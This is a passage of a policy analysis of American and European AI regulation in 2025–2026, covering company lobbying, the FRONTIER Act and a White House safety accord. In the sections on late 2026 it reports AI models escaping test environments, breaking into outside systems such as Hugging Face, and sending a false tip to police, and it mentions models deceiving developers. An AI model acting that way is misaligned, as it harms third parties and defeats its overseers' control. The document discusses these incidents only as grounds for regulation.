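In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom to let voluntary agreements count as compliance with state law. Its head of global affairs recommended in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) that California "consider frontier model developers compliant" if they had signed a framework such as the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI had agreed to work with CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, and said it intended to sign the code.

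OpenAI argued that federal agencies can run tests involving classified or sensitive information that a state cannot, and that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. Both arguments have some force, but they support accepting equivalent safeguards. OpenAI wanted California to accept a company's agreement to let CAISI evaluate a model for national security risks. Such an agreement does not protect whistleblowers, require the company to report incidents to California or make it follow its published framework.

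If California had agreed, state law would have let a voluntary commitment replace a binding rule. The legislature accepted a much narrower version in SB 53, which lets the state's emergency office treat a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict.

Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not name SB 53 in the letter, so it is more accurate to say that the company sought a way around the bill than that it formally opposed it.

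### The European code of practice

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one accepted way to meet these duties. Companies that do not sign the code have the same duties.

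Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, but it gave up a simple way to show that it was complying.

The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Because it is backed by law, the code is much stronger than the White House or Seoul pledges.

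### Federal preemption

Some companies and the Trump administration also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state AI rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without a federal safety law to replace them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and a later attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

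In December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and the effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

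Seeking federal preemption of state AI laws counts as forestalling regulation when a company offers voluntary cooperation in return, as OpenAI did in March 2025. A federal law that preempts state laws but imposes strong duties of its own is different, because it replaces one binding rule with another.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a binding AI law on June 4, 2026. It would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

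In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models, though states could still regulate how people use them. The audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any attempt to restrict the states, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the idea "a generational mistake" (both quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

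Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the frontier-model bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with four co-sponsors from both parties (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Its sponsors say it would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest federal AI regulation proposed so far, but says Congress is unlikely to pass it without weakening it.

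At a conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Sam Liccardo, another member of Congress, said at the same conference that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, the companies' voluntary reports may have made those parts of the bill easier to pass.

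Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in September 2025 that would make federal review of advanced models mandatory, but it has made less progress. Hawley was still calling for its passage in June 2026, after Trump had ordered a voluntary system, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### Money

Political spending gave companies and investors a more direct way to influence AI laws than safety pledges. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political committee, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee supports a national AI policy instead of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees and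 had committed about $65 million by February 2026.

That same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The early sums from Leading the Future and Meta were together about eight times as large. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not prove OpenAI's policy, though legislators may not have made that distinction. Legislators can dismiss a weak pledge, but a well-funded campaign against one bill's sponsor may discourage others from proposing similar bills.

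### The turn of August and September 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and California's SB 53 did not require the company to report the break-in. On August 21, OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked California to strengthen it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026)). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

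The gap resulted partly from how legislators had defined a critical safety incident. Most categories in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developers, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The legislature had narrowed the definition to meet industry objections, though even the earlier wording might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

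Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called OpenAI's request a surprising reversal and said the company had opposed the same bill in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that OpenAI was breaking with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. OpenAI had begun to change its position earlier, when it supported SB 53 after Newsom signed it and then backed the New York and Illinois laws. In 2026 it also "strongly" supported SB 1119, a California bill on chatbot safeguards for teenagers.

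OpenAI gave up little by making the August request, since the legislative session was about to end and the proposal mainly covered the kind of incident the company had just suffered. But Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's conduct on the California bills, observed that the request also gave legislators a useful admission that a model can be dangerous before its release. Lehane went further and called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, which he thought might be possible in early 2027.

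In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. Critics suspected them of trying to impress investors before their companies' stock market listings, according to KSL, a Utah news site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies. On September 29 both companies signed the White House accord, whose terms were weaker than what either had publicly demanded, as the newsletter AI Central points out. They could still support a law after signing, so the accord does not prove that their calls for regulation were insincere. How they act when Congress votes on a law will be better evidence.

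### Do large companies want rules that burden their rivals?

AI Central accuses the leading developers of *regulatory capture*, or shaping regulation to serve themselves. It argues that they already have the safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees that new rules would require, while smaller competitors would have to pay for them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat against competitors.

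Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. If audits cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 2 percent. Developers that publish their models' weights may face a further problem, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model that other people have downloaded.

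The charge of regulatory capture does not fit the companies' record well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, although it would have exempted nearly all their smaller competitors. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers. Trade groups warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would devastate startups, then complained in 2025 that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. Capture remains a risk for companies just above the $500 million threshold, and would become a serious one if Congress lowered the threshold or wrote a particular company's methods into law.

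Companies also have a legitimate reason to want rules that bind their competitors, since the leading developers have tied some of their safeguards to what others do. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A law could remove the excuse that competitors would not slow down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

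Legislators need to know more about a rule than whether it would burden a competitor. They also need to know whether it makes the largest developers do anything new. SB 53 is modest by that standard, since Anthropic said it already followed most of the practices the law requires. Twice-yearly audits with full access would be a much bigger change, even for Anthropic.

### Company by company

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 before it passed | EU code |
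|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said benefits likely outweighed costs | Supported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept other agreements instead | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No registered position | Signed |
| Microsoft | Wrote to legislators | No registered position | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | No registered position | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No registered position | Signed only the safety chapter |

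Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting binding rules while they were undecided, when support matters most, but it also helped weaken SB 1047.

OpenAI changed its position the most. In 2024 it cited its pledges in a letter opposing a bill, and in 2025 it asked California to accept voluntary agreements in place of state requirements. Those are the clearest attempts by a single AI developer to substitute voluntary measures for law. By August 2026 it was asking for a stricter law, although it had not yet had to support one in a close vote.

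Google and Microsoft signed voluntary commitments under their own names, while trade groups did most of the public lobbying against SB 53. This makes it hard to tell how strongly either company opposed the bill. Meta has resisted regulation more openly, by refusing to sign the EU code and paying for political campaigns.

xAI does not fit either camp. Musk supported SB 1047, and the company accepted the safety part of the European code. But in December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and that Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override.

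## The White House accord and the voluntary federal framework of 2026

Trump ended Biden's requirement that AI developers share safety test results. In June 2026, he asked developers to let officials see their models before release, but let the companies decide whether to do so.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

Under the order of June 2, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. According to The Next Web, a company that declines faces no penalty. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs, in response to flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order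 explicitly does not create a licence, permit or approval requirement for new models.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it in late May after objections from the industry, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser. PBS quoted Trump as explaining that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. PBS also reports that the earlier version was voluntary too. The companies were therefore objecting to the length of a review they could refuse, which suggests that some of them did not expect refusing to be easy.

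The government then kept the detailed framework private. In August, Fortune (2026) described some of its reported terms. During the 30 days, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access in detail, and employees, possibly including the developer's own, would have limited access to it. The framework apparently excluded models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worried Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

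This last complaint shows how a voluntary review can affect companies that take no part in it. If buyers treat the review as a mark of safety, companies outside the review lose sales, and a company that cannot read the framework has no way to qualify.

### Was the review voluntary in practice?

The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system because, in the weeks after Trump signed, Anthropic's models were placed under export controls and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its customers overnight is likely to treat a request for early access as an order.

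The argument is convincing for OpenAI, which waited for an approval that no law required. It is less convincing for the other developers, because the public evidence of pressure concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration had other disputes with Anthropic.

Even if the review was compulsory in practice, it lacked most of what makes a binding rule useful. When a rule is public, a company can learn what it must do, a court can decide whether officials have exceeded their powers, and outsiders can see whether the government treats competitors alike. Officials who use export controls to enforce a private framework can be strict with one company and lenient with another, and nobody outside can tell whether safety was the reason.

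### The accord of September 29

The June order mainly concerned what people might do with a powerful model, but from July the alarm was about what models did on their own. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By late September Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Common Dreams (2026).

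On September 29 Trump invited more than a dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House. Six signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

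The accord is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of them. Each company agrees to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways
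2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. Near the end, the signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They add that they are committed to the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

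In the written accord, the companies did not ask for anything in return. It has no withdrawal clause like the one in the 1977 air-bag contracts. But the phrase "it may make sense" does not commit anyone to support a law, and Trump called the agreement only "morally binding".

### What the accord leaves out

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the accord's main omissions. The accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. It does not define who counts as independent or specify what an auditor must test or how. Companies do not have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

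If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee has to make sure that the company fixes it, but the company could release the model first. The accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press that the 2023 pledges had included specific guidelines for tests and public reports, which the new accord lacks (KSL).

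The accord goes further than the 2023 pledges in one important respect. The pledges asked for outside testing of models, while the accord asks for an outside check on the company's controls and gives directors a duty to follow up. National Law Review describes this as the most interesting part. Banks and other regulated businesses have long used the same sequence of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight. A requirement to have working controls may also stay useful for longer than a detailed technical rule.

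The comparison with finance also shows a weakness in the accord. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law limits what else those auditors may do for a client. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress also created a body to inspect them. An AI developer, by contrast, can satisfy the accord with an auditor who reads the company's own documents and asks few questions.

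### The case for flexibility

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord an innovative solution and a "valuable building block" for regulation. It expects outside audits to catch faulty procedures before they cause harm. It also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, because licensing schemes tend to be rigid. If something goes wrong, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

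These advantages matter in a field that changes so quickly. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests in 2024, current models would pass them easily. But this is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against a law requiring audits, which could let auditors choose the tests and still penalise companies that refuse to be audited. The bills now in Congress include an audit requirement.

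Cato itself points out that a new developer that never signed would have no obligations, and that smaller companies had no part in writing standards that may later apply to them. The government's powers are also undefined. Cato asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and whether officials might punish a failure with export controls, as they had with Anthropic's models. An agreement this vague can fail to restrain companies the administration favours while letting it punish those it dislikes.

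### The case for a law

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom. He was especially worried that serious problems might come before voluntary arrangements had matured, because new generations of models now arrive within weeks. That speed is also the usual argument for flexibility.

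Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, doubted that the auditors and internal teams would be free enough to do their work, telling the Associated Press that a company can put undue pressure on both. Events at OpenAI added to this concern. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In October, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The accord does not protect employees who report that the controls are failing.

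Myers West went further and said that self-regulation had consistently failed. That is too sweeping, since carmakers kept their braking pledge and nuclear plants improved under INPO. But the accord doesn't let outsiders follow each company's progress, as they could with the carmakers, and it has no regulator behind it, as INPO did.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken pledge?

Cato's strongest claim is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce a public promise. The agency's governing law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has long considered a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The statement does not have to be part of a contract, so a promise on a website or in a signed accord can qualify.

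The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. This sequence is typical because the FTC generally has to obtain an order before it can fine a company for deceptive statements. For AI developers, the proceedings could continue for years after they had replaced the models in question.

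How well the law would work depends on what a company had said. Four hypothetical cases show the range:

- A company announces that it has hired an independent auditor when it has not. This is a false statement of fact, and the easiest case for the FTC.
- An auditor finds the company's controls poor, but the company keeps calling them "robust". The FTC would have to show what customers understood by the word, and the company could find experts to defend it.
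- A company drops its auditor after a year and says so publicly. It has broken its promise, but customers are no longer being misled, and the FTC would have to argue that the original promise was deceptive.
- A company audits its controls honestly, learns that they are weak and releases the model anyway. It may have deceived nobody.

The last case is the most dangerous of the four, and deception law barely covers it. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair to consumers, but it would have to prove substantial harm, and the pledge would add little to its case. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. In California, SB 53 partly fills the gap by penalizing false safety statements and companies that violate their own safety frameworks.

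Enforcement also depends on the FTC's willingness to act. After the lunch, the FTC said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, but nothing indicates that the investigation concerns the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead the task force negotiating the accord's details with the companies. He would know the promises well, but he might be reluctant to declare publicly that they had failed.

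Other lawsuits may prove more important. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. That case does not depend on the accord. In a later case, a court might treat the accord's four layers as the normal standard of care, which could count against even a developer that never signed. Cato raises this possibility but warns that it would take time.

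### Deadlines, but no audit date

The September text contained no dates. Trump had said he would appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock, ending around mid-February 2027, and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

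The accord does not require developers to report incidents. But when Anthropic disclosed that month that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notification was "not optional". As with the June review, officials described a voluntary arrangement as if it were a legal duty. A developer could reasonably fear the consequences of not reporting without knowing which incidents it had to report or how quickly.

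On December 3, the task force met with all six companies and agreed on the first dates. The commitments below come from the White House statement, as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A description of the team and its powers |
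| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The announcement itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | A record of the meeting |

The deadlines improve the accord because a company can visibly miss one. They also make the FTC's job slightly easier, since a false claim to have met a deadline is easier to prove than a failure to be "robust". But only the third commitment is inherently public, and the fifth is just an aim. The companies set the minimum standards themselves. As Stan points out, they have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

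Four weeks is also a short time to find a firm that understands frontier models, has no other business with the developer and can negotiate full access to its systems. Some companies had already begun. In October OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. According to CNA (2026), the White House said the auditors will "monitor model safety", a phrase that could cover anything from a continuous presence inside the company to an annual letter.

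### What the public prefers

No published poll seems to have asked Americans about the accord. The closest is AIPI's 2026 survey, in which most voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. According to Built In, 80 percent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup poll said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed, so the result does not show how many would accept a voluntary programme in place of a law.

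Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agreement could still reduce the demand for a law, mainly if people believed that the whole industry had joined. Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign. Voters who hear Zuckerberg's version may find the accord more reassuring than they would if they knew who had signed. Public criticism may weaken this effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" on the day the accord came out.

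### The four questions

A binding federal rule was possible in September but not imminent. Members of both parties had introduced bills, but Trump opposed legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch, called agreement in Congress "elusive". He also said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The threat of binding rules has grown since then, because the Democrats won both houses in November. The second set of deadlines falls four weeks after the new Congress meets. The government arranged the offer, as it did with Coleman's air-bag programme, so the timing reflects the administration's needs as well as the companies'.

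It is too early to know how much the accord adds. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had an internal safety group and a board committee to oversee it. The accord may change more at xAI and Nvidia, neither of which answered the Associated Press's questions about it. Outside audits would be the main addition, since neither California's law nor New York's requires them. The companies have not committed to giving auditors access or to publishing the results, and the value of the audits depends on both.

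Politicians have already used the accord as a reason not to legislate. Trump cited the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Johnson called for voluntary commitments while the bills were pending. Basu contrasts Sacks, who treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety, with Amodei, who called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". No signatory seems to have cited the accord against a particular bill. Fiefia's bill in Utah may be an early test, if the companies or their trade groups tell legislators there that federal audits have made it unnecessary.

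No one can yet say whether the accord will shrink. Between September and December it became more specific, the opposite of what happened to GM's air-bag plans. The companies would have the best opportunity to cut back their commitments if Congress overrode state AI laws without passing safety requirements of its own, because they would then face little threat of regulation from Congress or the states.
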